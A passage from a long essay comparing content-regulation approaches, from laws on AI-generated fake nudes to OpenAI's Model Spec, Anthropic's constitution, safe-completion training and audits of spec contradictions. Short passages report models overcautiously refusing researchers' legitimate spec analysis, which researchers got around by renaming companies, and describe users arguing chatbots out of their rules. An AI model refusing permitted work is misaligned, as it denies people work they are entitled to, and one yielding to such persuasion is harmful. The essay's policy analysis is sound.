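None of the definitions clearly covers the colleague in the dog collar. The British one comes closest, because it includes a person doing something a reasonable person would consider sexual. This test calls for a judgment about meaning, and a court could apply it to a fully dressed woman. European Parliament's *AI Act*, a press release about the European ban, quotes a member saying that people use these apps to humiliate, degrade and objectify women, but the ban covers only some of the pictures that do so.

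The laws also treat realism differently. Under the European law, a picture is realistic if it shows the person's face, voice or body credibly, however implausible the setting, so a lifelike nude of a mayor on the moon would count. Under the American law, a picture counts only if a reasonable person, looking at the whole of it, couldn't tell it from a real one, so the setting might well put the same picture outside the law.

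The European ban applies to systems, so a court or regulator has to decide when a company is responsible for what its generator can do. The company breaks the law in either of two situations:

1. It supplies a system whose intended purpose is to make the forbidden material.
2. It supplies a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly make such material without significant technical modification, and it has not taken "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent this and to correct misuse.

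An organization that uses the system breaks the law only if its purpose is to make the material. The AI Act's definition of a user also doesn't cover purely personal activity, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate would face national criminal law instead.

This combines a list of body parts with a judgment about what a company could reasonably have done. The list gives developers fair notice of which pictures to prevent, but "reasonable and adequate" is a much less clear guide to how hard they must try. The Commission is still consulting on draft guidelines, and according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), the consultation runs until 8 January 2027, more than a month after the ban took effect. Earlier in the year, a national regulator told Tech Policy Press, for *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement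 Remains Unclear*, that the practical arrangements for enforcement were not yet fully defined.

### Satire, proof of consent and over-blocking

Satire is the best reason not to require consent for every altered picture. A prime minister is unlikely to consent to a picture of himself as a baby throwing toys out of a pram. The European ban avoids this problem by covering only intimate or sexually explicit material, and it excludes "cartoonish or physically impossible depictions". A cartoonist can still draw the prime minister as the emperor with no clothes, but a satirist can't make a lifelike photograph of the same scene, even if every reader recognises the satire. The American law makes an exception for matters of public concern, which may leave more room for satire.

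Satire seems to lose little without lifelike images, since a drawing can make nearly every point that a photograph could. But satire does help explain why lawmakers kept explicitness in their definitions. Lack of consent is enough to justify banning explicit pictures but not clothed ones, so a law that covered the dog collar would also need a word such as "degrading". That word describes many political cartoons, and an American court might find it as vague as the adjectives in the Dallas film ordinance. Part of the gap is therefore deliberate, even though it leaves the colleague with little protection.

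Consent is hard to prove even where the law is clear. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that studies the social effects of automated systems, notes that apps advertised for sexualizing photographs of real people usually don't verify consent. Under the European law, a system intended for intimate pictures should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. A tick-box would not achieve much, because someone willing to fake a nude would presumably also lie about consent. A stronger check might match the photograph to an identity document and a live image of the face. The company would then hold a database linking people's names to their nude pictures, and a breach could seriously harm them. Even a perfect identity check could not show that the person agreed freely.

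A general image generator can avoid having to judge consent by refusing to make sexualized pictures of any real person. This also turns away people who consent to such pictures of themselves, but they can hire a photographer. The rule is probably right for most products, because a developer might be wrong about consent, and wrongly making a fake nude harms the person depicted much more than a wrongful refusal harms someone who consented.

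The harder cases involve requests that are not sexual. The European law allows mammograms, anatomical simulations and virtual clothes-fitting, either because they expose no intimate parts or because the person has consented. It also allows doctors to use such pictures in an emergency if a patient cannot consent. But a company may still block a breast-surgery simulation to be safe. Euronews (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, and the ban contains no matching penalty for refusing a surgeon. Gao and colleagues collected their complaints from users of tools that were already cautious before this fine existed.

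Extra caution at the big companies may also do little for most victims. AlgorithmWatch observed in April 2026 that most large general systems already had safeguards. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. The count includes members whose names merely appeared on such sites or in leftover search results. Manipulated sexual pictures of eight members, all women, were still online. Another 22 members appeared on pages that linked to a "nudifier" app beside their biography or portrait.

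Most of this harm occurs on small sites, often based outside the EU, which are unlikely to heed EU guidelines. Shultz and colleagues note that American and British rules now require such pictures to be removed within 48 hours, while EU law sets no fixed deadline. They want the EU to place duties on the app stores, payment companies and web hosts that these sites depend on, and to require search engines to delist a site's pages once the authorities have seized it.

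## Model specifications: listed limits, stated reasons and judging the output

The filters and laws on fake nudes specify which pictures a company should stop, but a company that builds a chatbot also has to instruct the model on what it may put in a story. Some developers do this in a model specification, a long document that sets out how a model should behave and why. The developer uses it to train or test the model. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes one for its Claude models, which it calls a constitution. OpenAI relies more on written instructions and Anthropic more on the model's judgment, though each uses both.

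### Three kinds of limit in the Model Spec

In the version of the Model Spec dated 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) divides the content its models should not produce into three groups:

1. Prohibited content, which the model must never produce. The only entry is sexual content involving minors, real or fictional.
2. Restricted content, such as workable instructions for making weapons or drugs, and private information about people. A good reason for asking makes no difference. The one exception covers material that the user has supplied.
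3. Sensitive content, such as erotica and extreme gore. The model may produce it in "scientific, historical, news, artistic or other contexts where sensitive content is appropriate".

OpenAI says it kept the first group small to maximize users' freedom. Even within that group, the model may discuss the subject in sex education or in someone's account of abuse, as long as nothing is graphic.

The second group matters to novelists because many plots involve crimes. The model may not give a precise recipe for methamphetamine, with quantities, temperatures or durations, whatever the reason for the request. It can presumably still write a scene in which a character cooks the drug, including the fumes and the fear of being caught, as long as a reader couldn't use the scene as a recipe. Britain's harm test makes much the same distinction between depicting drugs and teaching people to make them.

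OpenAI also ranks its instructions by authority. The ban on sexual content involving minors is a "root" rule, which nobody can override in conversation. The rule on erotica and gore is one level lower, at "system", so OpenAI can vary it for a particular product or age group, but an outside company that builds an app on the model cannot. Swearing falls under a "guideline", the lowest level, which a user can override implicitly, for example by asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate. In 1939 the film association used several dozen entries to regulate bad language, with notes on words such as "nuts".

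OpenAI ranks its instructions by authority. When two conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority, and when two root principles conflict, it should default to doing nothing. This ranking fills a gap that Maltby found in the Production Code, which never explained how its principles related to its list of rules.

In December 2025, OpenAI updated the document to add principles for users aged 13 to 17, with whom the model should refuse immersive sexual or violent roleplay, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The current version, dated 18 August 2026, clarifies how the model should handle relationship-like conversations with teenagers and questions that rest on false premises. The notes list no change to the three groups for adults, but both updates also included small edits that OpenAI did not describe.

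Separate rules for teenagers serve the same purpose for a chatbot as ratings did for films. OpenAI was already moving toward age-based rules in October 2025, when it said it was exploring how to allow erotica and gore in "age-appropriate contexts" while still barring sexual deepfakes.

### Another couple on a train

The exception for "artistic" contexts does not allow the model to write explicit sex in every story. OpenAI uses an example to make this clear, because a short story is artistic in the ordinary sense of the word. When a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex in a train, the model should write one that is "non-graphic but still steamy". An explicit version counts as a violation.

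Hitchcock's ending to *North by Northwest*, with the train entering the tunnel, would presumably pass. In this example OpenAI has adopted something close to Joy's policy on suggestion. But Joy wanted inexperienced viewers to miss the point, while here the user has asked for a sexual story and everybody knows what it is about. OpenAI is limiting how much the text describes, not trying to make the sexual meaning deniable.

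OpenAI's rules do cover disguised versions of disallowed content, treating text written backwards, in code or in another language as the same content. A reader can recover an explicit story by reversing the letters, but can't recover an explicit scene from a fade-out.

Condemnation doesn't always make forbidden content acceptable either. If a user asks for a pamphlet recruiting young people to the terrorist group ISIS, the model must refuse. Adding a disclaimer would not help, because somebody could delete it and hand out the pamphlet. Lord gave a similar warning about films that condemned evil only at the end. But a user who asks for an example of propaganda, and an explanation of why it is harmful, should get a short quotation with criticism. Here OpenAI does require condemnation, and it treats the same quotation without criticism as a violation. Compensating moral values are more defensible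 here than in *Ann Vickers*, because the user asked for the criticism and no plot has to be changed to include it.

The model should also translate, summarize or classify restricted or sensitive material that a user pastes in, even though it wouldn't write the same material from scratch. OpenAI reasons that a user who already has the text gains little new ability to do harm, and that content moderators need this kind of help. The exception does not cover sexual content involving minors. An examiner who saw only the finished text could not apply this rule, because the text would not show whether the user had supplied the material.

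### Anthropic's constitution

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 contains seven absolute limits, which the company calls hard constraints. Most forbid Claude to help with catastrophic acts, such as building a biological weapon or seizing illegitimate power over a whole society. Only the ban on generating child sexual abuse material directly concerns depicted content.

For nearly everything else, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh benefits against costs. Creative work counts as a benefit. A realistic portrayal of a crime may well be worth writing, but Claude should consider whether the details could help somebody commit the crime. Anthropic also suggests that Claude imagine all the people who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would be best across all of them. Schauer made a related point about setting policy for a whole office of examiners.

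Anthropic prefers judgment to rules, though it grants that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot, and are harder for a clever user to argue a model out of. But rules fail in situations that the people who wrote them didn't foresee. Anthropic also worries about what else a model learns from following a rule where it makes no sense. For example, a model trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this does the person no good, might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person.

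### One scene under both documents

Suppose a novelist asks for a chapter about two soldiers who are lovers. They spend the night together before an attack, and in the morning a homemade bomb kills one of them.

Under the Model Spec, the love scene can be sexually charged but not explicit, as in the train example. The death can be bloody, since the rule covers only "extreme gore" and has an exception for art. OpenAI gives no example of a gory story alongside this rule, so the model has less guidance about wounds than about sex. The model must leave out workable instructions for the bomb. If the novelist makes one of the soldiers sixteen, the model has to leave out the sex altogether, though it could still write the attack.

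Anthropic's hard constraint would also rule out sex involving the sixteen-year-old. For the rest of the chapter, the constitution supplies considerations instead of answers. A company running a fiction service for adults might reasonably want a franker love scene than one running a homework helper, though Anthropic's separate usage policy may limit how far either can go. The bomb would probably not count as a weapon of mass destruction, so Claude would have to weigh the details. It should probably reach the same answer as OpenAI's model, because accurate quantities of explosive would not improve the chapter.

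The two documents would therefore lead to similar chapters in most cases. OpenAI's example makes the result easier for the novelist to predict. But it also applies to a serious writer whose scene needs to be explicit, and that writer has to persuade the model that "artistic" covers the book when it didn't cover the story on the train.

### Scoring the answer instead of the request

A specification has no effect until a developer trains the model on it or checks the model against it. OpenAI used to train its models mainly to judge the request, answering harmless requests in full and refusing harmful ones. This works badly when the same question has both harmless and harmful uses. A shopkeeper and a shoplifter might both ask how thieves get goods past the till, and a model trained this way would either help the shoplifter or refuse to help the shopkeeper.

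In August 2025 Yuan and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, described a replacement in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. OpenAI had used it to train GPT-5. The method works roughly as follows:

1. The model trains on sample answers that follow the content policy. Some answer in full, some give general information without dangerous details, and some decline and suggest something else.
2. The model writes its own answers to further requests.
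3. Graders score each answer for safety under the policy and for helpfulness.
4. The training process multiplies the two scores and uses the result as a reward, which makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely in future.

Because the two scores are multiplied, an answer has to do reasonably well on both. Suppose both run from 0 to 1. In this invented example, a detailed guide to shoplifting scores 0.9 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal scores 0.2 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so its reward is 0.2. A list of common methods, without instructions for carrying them out, scores 0.7 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so its reward is 0.7. In the Model Spec, OpenAI recommends this third answer for a shopkeeper.

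Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse. They also trained two models that differed only in the safety method, which is the better test because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways. They reported that the new method improved safety, especially on requests with both good and bad uses, made the remaining failures less severe, and made the models considerably more helpful. OpenAI ran these comparisons on its own models under its own policy. They are good evidence that the models followed the policy better, but they don't measure how many crimes, if any, the new method prevented.

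OpenAI changed the Model Spec to match in September 2025, replacing its old style of refusal with safe completion, which it expected to make answers near a safety boundary more helpful and transparent. In the October version, the model declines to write a sex scene between a school student and a teacher, but it offers a story without sexual detail about the psychological, ethical and legal consequences. Breen did something similar when he told Sturges how to restage the scene in Jean's cabin.

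The request still matters under the Model Spec. If a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, the model should work it out, since this is school geometry. If the user says they want to build the bomb and need to buy enough explosive, the model should refuse to do the same calculation. A grader who saw only the number could not tell the two cases apart. OpenAI's reason for refusing is that helping would implicitly endorse the crime. This reason concerns what the answer would mean, since anybody can look up the formula.

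OpenAI also tells the model never to ask users about their intent as a way of deciding whether to refuse. Someone planning a bombing would presumably lie, and everyone else would have to explain themselves. But without asking, the model may misjudge a request that one honest answer would have cleared up.

### Whether models learn better from rules or reasons

Safe completion still needs a policy for the graders to apply, and developers have tested how detailed a written policy should be. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic trained models using feedback from another model, which judged answers against written principles. In one experiment they replaced a list of specific principles with roughly a single instruction, to do what is best for humanity. The largest models they tested generalized from it quite well, becoming harmless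 assistants that expressed no desire for power, although the instruction didn't mention power. More detailed principles still gave better control over particular kinds of harm.

This experiment, which used models from 2023, suggests combining a few general principles for unforeseen problems with a list for known ones, much as the Production Code did. A model can learn from both at once, but the experiment doesn't show what the model will do when the two conflict.

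Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of reasons more directly in *Teaching Claude Why*, using older Claude models. They trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, then tested it in fictional dilemmas where it could misbehave itself. Its misbehavior fell to about zero, even though advising someone else is a different task from resisting temptation. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped. By contrast, training a model on cases closely resembling the test improved its score on the test but not its results on separate audits.

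The last result is the most useful for someone writing a specification. A model can learn a set of cases without learning what they have in common, much as the studios learned to follow the letter of the Code. But Kutasov and colleagues tested how a model behaves rather than what it depicts. A model that has learned not to deceive its developer may still be unable to judge how much gore suits a war novel.

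### Finding the gaps by making models disagree

A model can follow a specification consistently only if the specification gives a clear answer. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang and colleagues looked for cases where specifications don't. They generated a very large number of requests that each forced a model to favor one reasonable value over another, gave them to twelve models from four companies, and measured how far the answers diverged. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement.

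They also checked OpenAI's models against the Model Spec. Violations were several times more common on the requests where the models' responses differed most, which suggests the specification was unclear or contradictory for those requests. The three models that graded compliance agreed only moderately. Like the reviewers in the story about *Psycho*, they sometimes gave different verdicts on the same material.

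Disagreement between models is only an indirect sign of a problem in the specification, though. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, point out that two models may differ because their developers trained them differently, even if the document is clear. Models may also resolve a real contradiction in the same way and so show no disagreement. Likewise, comparing the local boards' cuts to *The Lady Eve* would not have shown whether any one board's law contradicted itself.

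### Auditing the text itself

Xie and colleagues examined the August 2026 release of the Model Spec. They first identified every statement that tells the model how to behave. OpenAI had already marked 279 of these, and the researchers added 126 that it had missed, for a total of 405 rules. For each rule, they recorded its level of authority, when it applies, what it requires, and any examples or exceptions that affect it.

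The researchers sorted the rules by topic into 32 groups, because checking every pair would have meant more than 80,000 comparisons, most of them between rules on unrelated subjects. Each group contained only rules with the same authority, since the ranking already settles conflicts between levels. A language model, Claude Opus 5, then searched each group for conflicts five times. To report a conflict, it had to describe a specific situation in which two rules applied, explain why no answer could satisfy both, and show that nothing in the surrounding text resolved the problem.

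The search produced 13 candidates, and two human reviewers accepted five:

- **Omissions required by law.** The model must obey local law, and it must tell users when it leaves something out for legal reasons. A law could forbid it to mention the omission.
- **Broken code.** If a user asks only for comments on a program that contains an error, the model should leave the rest of the program alone, but it should also produce code that runs.
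- **Translation without comment.** A developer wants only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", which another program will read. The model should add nothing, but it should also point out false premises.
- **Reassurance.** A parent describes putting a child at risk and asks the model to tell her she isn't a bad mother. One rule allows polite reassurance and another forbids flattery.
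- **Fiction.** The model should clearly state that fundamental human rights violations are wrong. When it helps with creative work, it should not impose an objective point of view. A user asks for a fictional monologue arguing that slavery should be legal.

The conflict over fiction is closest to the film cases. Breen would have wanted the story to condemn the slave owner somewhere. A novelist may want the slave owner's monologue to be persuasive so that readers understand how he justified himself, and a sentence of condemnation in the middle would ruin it.

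But this looks more like an ambiguity than a contradiction. As Xie and colleagues quote it, the first rule concerns "questions about fundamental human rights violations", and a request for a monologue is not quite a question. OpenAI could settle this by stating that the rule covers only what the model says in its own voice, not what a character says. The conflict between law and disclosure is harder to remove by redrafting, since a government may demand both that the model omit something and that it not disclose the omission.

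OpenAI's developers responded positively and began discussing all five conflicts. The study can't establish how many remain, because nobody has a complete list to compare its results with, but it does show that careful checking helps. When the researchers gave a model the whole document and asked for inconsistencies, it produced 9 or 16 candidates, depending on the setup, and none was a real conflict. A common mistake was to notice two passages in tension but miss an exception nearby. When the researchers used the same groups of rules but didn't require the supporting arguments, the model reported 221 conflicts, of which three were real.

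Over-inclusive filters also hindered the researchers' own work. Commercial models often refused to analyze the specification in depth until the researchers replaced the names of OpenAI and its products with invented ones. Another model, Claude Fable 5.1, blocked most of their requests under Anthropic's restrictions on cyberattack material, although the researchers were checking a document for contradictions.

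### What more rules would buy

The search cost about $56, so a company could afford to repeat it after every revision. It was possible because OpenAI had written so many separate instructions, and contradictions would be much harder to find in a general request to use good judgment.

In *Granite. Trust Policy Tools* (2026), Baracaldo and colleagues at IBM argue for specific rules because people interpret policies in ordinary prose differently, so nobody can reliably enforce or test them. In their format, each entry describes one risk and lists what a reply may and may not contain, how the model should decline, and which error the software should log. A lawyer can read the entry, and a program can use it to generate test questions or check replies. Numbered versions let an auditor find which policy applied when something went wrong. IBM needed such a record when it sought certification for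 its model development process.

A list of limits suits a company that uses a model for one purpose. A bank can decide in advance how its chatbot should discuss a competitor, but anyone would struggle to list everything a novelist's characters might do. A checker also has to interpret the entries, and putting praise for violence on the list doesn't make it easier to decide whether a reply contains it.

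Rules also give people notice. OpenAI acknowledges that a model could in theory derive many of its default behaviors from general principles, but says that working them out on the fly would be impractical and would make the model less predictable. The notice is incomplete, since the public version of the Model Spec may leave out some details. Still, a user whose story the model refuses can read the train example, while users of the image generators with secret word lists had no comparable text to consult.

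Rules are harder to argue with than a person's judgment, and this matters more for a chatbot than it did for a censor's office. Sturges could charm Breen only by letter and in meetings, while a user can try a hundred arguments on a chatbot in an afternoon and keep the one that works. OpenAI tells its models not to let a user's message change how they interpret a higher-ranking rule, even if the message makes a moral argument. Anthropic likewise wants Claude to keep to its hard constraints even when it can't immediately answer an argument for crossing one.

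OpenAI accepts some over-inclusiveness in return. In one of its examples, a 41-year-old father who is thinking of voting for a candidate asks the model to change his mind. The model may give him general arguments for the other side but may not tailor them to him, even though he asked it to. OpenAI explains that otherwise anyone could get targeted propaganda by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. The model can't check who is typing, so the honest father gets a less useful answer.

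Each rule added to a list can also conflict with every existing one, so doubling the 405 rules would roughly quadruple the number of pairs that could conflict. Relying on judgment avoids this problem but is harder to test. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026), Guo and Wolfe present tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec, which they call "a north star" because the models don't yet follow it fully. A tester can check the ban on explicit sex in the train story by asking for the story many times and reading the results. To check whether a model recognizes a context where sensitive content "is appropriate", the tester first has to decide what is appropriate in each case, and two testers may disagree.

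## What the cases imply for writing a content policy

Every regulator in these cases had to choose what to check, and people who wanted to evade the check adapted to it. The regulator then usually changed the check, and the change had its own drawbacks.

| Case | What the regulator judged | How people got round it | How the regulator adapted | What the adaptation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production Code, early 1930s | Mostly elements | Studios dropped forbidden scenes but kept the themes | Bans on whole subjects; compulsory punishment or remorse | Serious films on those subjects; muddled plots |
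| *The Lady Eve* | Meaning | Hints that the film never confirmed | Negotiation over staging | Staff time, for a result that several local boards rejected |
| *Psycho* | An element, nudity, seen at full speed | Cutting that suggested more than it showed | Another screening, of revised scenes | Verdicts that may have changed between viewings |
| *The Moon Is Blue* | Meaning | Release without a seal | A looser Code, then age ratings | The power to keep material from adults |
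| Dallas film board | Effect on the young | Nobody needed to; the dispute went to court | The Supreme Court required clearer definitions | Freedom to act on harms nobody had defined |
| American rule on expletives | An element, by counting | Muted words | A two-thirds vote to excuse the count | Exceptions that producers can't predict |
| British video prosecutions | Effect | Small distributors ignored the voluntary ratings | A list of suspect titles, then compulsory certificates | Films that no jury had condemned; approval for most new tapes |
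| Image prompt filters | Words in the request | Innocent words for forbidden pictures | Classifiers that check the picture | More computing; wrongly blocked look-alikes |
| Fake nudes | Elements, and later consent | Degrading pictures of clothed people | X's limit on bikinis; Britain's rule on underwear | Caution that can also block legitimate pictures |
| OpenAI's chatbots | The request, and later the answer | Innocent reasons for harmful requests | Training that scores the answer | A long policy for graders, with some contradictions |

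Regulators tended to end up using both lists and judgment, whichever they started with. American raters can override their expletive count by special vote when it gives a silly result. Britain's prosecutors listed titles because shopkeepers couldn't predict what a jury would find corrupting. A company writing a content policy will probably need both too, so it has to decide which questions to settle in advance and which to leave to a reviewer.

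### Six requests

Suppose a company runs an image generator for a general audience and doesn't want it to produce gruesome pictures. Its rule list says "no blood, no open wounds". Six users make these requests:

| Request | Rule list | What the purpose calls for |
|---|---|---|
| A first-aid diagram of a nosebleed | Blocks | Allow |
| A drawing of a surgical operation for a textbook | Blocks | Allow |
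| An anti-war painting of a bloodstained soldier | Blocks | Allow |
| A lingering series of close-ups of a strangling, without blood | Allows | Block |
| A corpse under a sheet, framed to dwell on the agony of the death | Allows | Unclear |
| A gaping wound, shown for shock | Blocks | Block |

The list gets only the last request clearly right. It blocks three pictures that would upset almost no one, and it allows the strangling because there is no blood.

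A longer list would do better but would still give some wrong results. An exception for medical pictures would allow the diagram and the drawing, and an exception for art would allow the soldier, but the user who wants the gaping wound could then ask for an oil painting of it. Adding "strangling" to the list would block the close-ups, but it would also block a diagram for a self-defense class. A few more changes would probably be enough to handle these six requests, but other requests would require different changes.

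Under an outcome judgment, a reviewer would instead decide whether a general audience would find the picture gruesome, considering what it shows, how closely it dwells on suffering and why. A sensible reviewer should get five of the six right, but two reviewers may both follow this instruction and still disagree about the corpse. One may say that the picture shows only a sheet, like many news photographs. The other may point to the fingers clawing at the hem and the cloth stretched over an open mouth, and say that the whole composition is about pain.

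*RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of how well models apply moderation rules to pictures with text, leaves such cases out. Its expert adjudicators did not simply take the majority's answer, and they removed a case if they could not reach a stable reading of the policy. A company can't remove a request that a customer has just made, but it can offer something between refusing and fully complying, such as the same covered body seen from across the room. This makes a mistake in either direction less serious.

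If a single model does the reviewing, the company may never find out that the corpse was a hard case. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that a model applying a contested term has to pick one interpretation. The model would report only "block" or "allow", not that half of the company's human reviewers would have said the opposite. A clearer definition wouldn't entirely solve this. If the policy defines gruesome pictures as ones that dwell on bodily suffering, reviewers can still disagree about how much dwelling is too much.

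These six requests make the list look worse than it is, because they were chosen to test borderline cases. Most users of an image generator want things like birthday cards and pictures of dogs, which both methods allow. To choose between the methods, the company also needs to know how often each one makes mistakes in ordinary use and how serious those mistakes are.

### What each method costs

Kaplow expected rules to cost more to write and standards to cost more to apply, so the better choice depends partly on how many decisions there will be. The following figures are invented to illustrate the comparison:

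| | Rule list | Outcome judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting the policy | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Share of decisions that are wrong | 8% | 5% |
| Cost of errors per decision, at $20 an error | $1.60 | $1.00 |
| Human review per decision | $0.50 | $5.00 |
| Machine review per decision | $0.001 | $0.01 |

Whether a content policy uses a rule list or outcome judgments, its total cost is the cost of drafting it plus the number of decisions multiplied by the cost of review and errors per decision.

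With human reviewers, a decision costs $2.10 under the rule list and $6.00 under the outcome judgment. The rule list costs $90,000 more to draft but saves $3.90 per decision, so it becomes cheaper overall after about 23,000 decisions. With machine reviewers, a decision costs $1.601 under the rule list and $1.01 under the outcome judgment. The outcome judgment is then cheaper both to draft and to use, so it costs less at any number of decisions. Over a million decisions, including drafting, the outcome judgment costs about $1.02 million and the rule list about $1.70 million.

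Machine judgment is affordable. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) had several models review 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Reviewing them all once with GPT-5.6 cost between $17 and $63, or roughly 0.4 to 1.6 cents per post. The cost was higher when the instructions included more of the policy, so a detailed policy adds a little expense every time a model reads it.

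The result depends on the error rates, which are much less certain. Once review costs a cent or less, errors make up nearly all of the running cost. If both methods were wrong 5 percent of the time, the rule list would save only $0.009 per decision and would take 10 million decisions to recover its drafting cost. If the rates were reversed, with the rule list wrong 5 percent of the time and the outcome judgment 8 percent, the rule list would be cheaper after about 148,000 decisions, which a popular image generator could easily make. With human reviewers, the outcome judgment would be cheaper at every volume only if the rule list's error rate were at least 22.5 percentage points higher.

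A short instruction to use good judgment may not achieve the 5 percent error rate in the table. When Majumdar and colleagues gave models only brief definitions of forbidden categories, the models flagged far more posts than human reviewers did. Adding detailed rules roughly halved the flags and improved accuracy. A company might therefore have to spend nearly as much on writing guidance for an outcome judgment as on writing a rule list. With machine reviewers, the outcome judgment would still be cheaper at the error rates in the table, but much of the guidance would resemble a rule list.

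A single error rate can also mislead when violations are rare. In the random sample of Bluesky posts, human reviewers judged only 2.7 percent to be unsafe. The best model, Gemini 3.5, caught 67 percent of those, and 55 percent of the posts it flagged were unsafe. In every thousand posts, it therefore missed about 9 and wrongly flagged about 15, an error rate of 2.4 percent. Allowing every post would catch none of the unsafe ones, yet the error rate would be only slightly higher, at 2.7 percent.

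A content policy should therefore assign a separate dollar cost to each of the two kinds of error. If a missed violation costs $100 and a wrongful block costs $5, the model's errors cost about $965 per thousand posts and the lazy reviewer's cost $2,700. The right amounts depend on the subject. For example, a missed fake nude should cost more than a missed gory painting.

These sums also leave out the burden on users, which doesn't appear in the company's accounts. An illustrator who can't tell whether a bloodstain will be allowed may waste an afternoon on requests or give up on the picture.

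### State the purpose

The policy should explain its purpose, as Lord's draft of the Production Code did before the film companies left out his explanations. The image company could write, "People of any age should be able to use this product without seeing pictures that dwell on bodily suffering." A reviewer who reads this has a reason to allow the nosebleed and stop the strangling.

It also helps to tell reviewers how to read the rules. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which five models judged whether chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from an Anthropic constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. Giving the models a method for interpreting the five most disputed rules, such as reading them narrowly or broadly,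 generally reduced disagreement, though some methods worked better for some rules than for others.

However, a stated purpose can weaken the rules. A reviewer who thinks a picture serves the purpose may ignore a rule that forbids it, and a user may try to persuade a model to do the same. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) offers a partial answer. OpenAI states its broad goals at the start of the document, but it wants its models to use them only to interpret unclear instructions, not to pursue them directly. The image company could likewise let reviewers use the purpose to interpret "open wound" but not to override an absolute ban.

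Drafters may also prefer a vague purpose in the hope that colleagues who disagree will all sign it. However, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) found in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* that more ambiguous proposals from public consultations in Taiwan and Austria did not attract broader support from opposing groups. The finding is only suggestive, because simulated people supplied the ambiguity scores and a consultation isn't a company meeting.

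### Keep absolute bans for what no context excuses

A drafter can test a proposed absolute ban by looking for a picture that breaks it but ought to be allowed. The ban on blood fails this test because it would prohibit a picture of a nosebleed. The Code's ban on childbirth would also have failed. OpenAI's ban on sexual content involving minors passes, because the company found no artistic or scientific purpose that would justify an exception.

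*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) adds that firm rules make most sense where mistakes would be very serious, where individual judgment may not be reliable enough, or where people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment.

Even a well-chosen absolute ban will sometimes block something valuable, such as help for a researcher who studies abuse. The company has to accept this, because an exception for researchers would also admit anyone who claimed to be one. A more common danger is that bans multiply, because each scandal produces a demand for another. The 1927 list already had eleven. The company could require anyone who proposes a new absolute ban to show in writing that no context would excuse the material.

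### Treat listed elements as evidence

For everything else, a listed element should count as evidence, but not proof, that a picture is gruesome. Britain's harm test treats drugs and violence in much the same way. The image company's policy could list blood, open wounds, visible agony and close attention to a death as warning signs, and explain that a picture may be acceptable with one of them or gruesome with none.

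OpenAI's first Model Spec used a similar form. Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content* quotes the spec's default rule against anything unsuitable for "a conversation in a professional setting", which "may include" erotica and extreme gore. The standard was whether content suited that setting, and the listed items were examples of what likely would not.

This approach gives users less notice than a list does. The illustrator knows that blood matters but not whether this bloodstain will be allowed. Hurried reviewers may also turn the warning signs back into a list, as Breen's office turned compensating moral values into a formula. The American rule on expletives suggests a compromise, in which the listed element sets the usual result and reviewers must state a reason for departing from it. The illustrator would then know to expect a refusal unless the context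 clearly justified the blood.

### Publish decided examples

Examples restore some of the lost notice, provided they come with reasons. A writer can learn more about what is allowed from OpenAI's train story than a director could from the British prosecutors' bare list of titles.

*Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026) tested how much it helps to explain rules in more detail. O'Herlihy and Català, who work for Reddit, had a model check 37,286 decisions from a large Reddit community against three versions of the same rules. Given only the rules' headings, the model classified 18.2 percent of the decisions as cases where the rules could support the opposite decision. Adding short descriptions and examples reduced this to 8.8 percent, and the full text, with exceptions and more examples, reduced it only slightly further, to 7.4 percent.

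Examples can even replace detailed rules. In the Bluesky study, the best model did about as well when it learned from past decisions as when it read the written policy, but the examples roughly tripled the cost. Adding a few well-chosen examples to the rules is probably better value.

OpenAI says it prefers a few examples close to the line between acceptable and unacceptable answers. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thought that many examples in an earlier version of the spec were too convenient and called this its biggest general flaw. The image company should publish its decision on the corpse, since it would learn little from publishing the one on the gaping wound.

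Publishing that decision also shows people how to make an unpleasant picture that just passes. O'Herlihy and Català warn that overly specific policies can create loopholes, and the studios that stayed within the letter of the Code are evidence for this. But determined users would find the boundary by trial and error anyway. The company can also say that an example illustrates the purpose and doesn't promise the same result for every similar picture.

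### Measure reviewers' disagreement

Before adopting a policy, the company should give several reviewers the same test pictures and see where they differ. Dong and colleagues score disagreement as 4*x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the share of reviewers who would allow a picture. The score is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly. If ten reviewers divide nine to one over the corpse, the score is 0.36. The researchers ask each reviewer both whether the policy permits something and whether it prohibits it, so that a reviewer who can't tell counts as half a vote each way.

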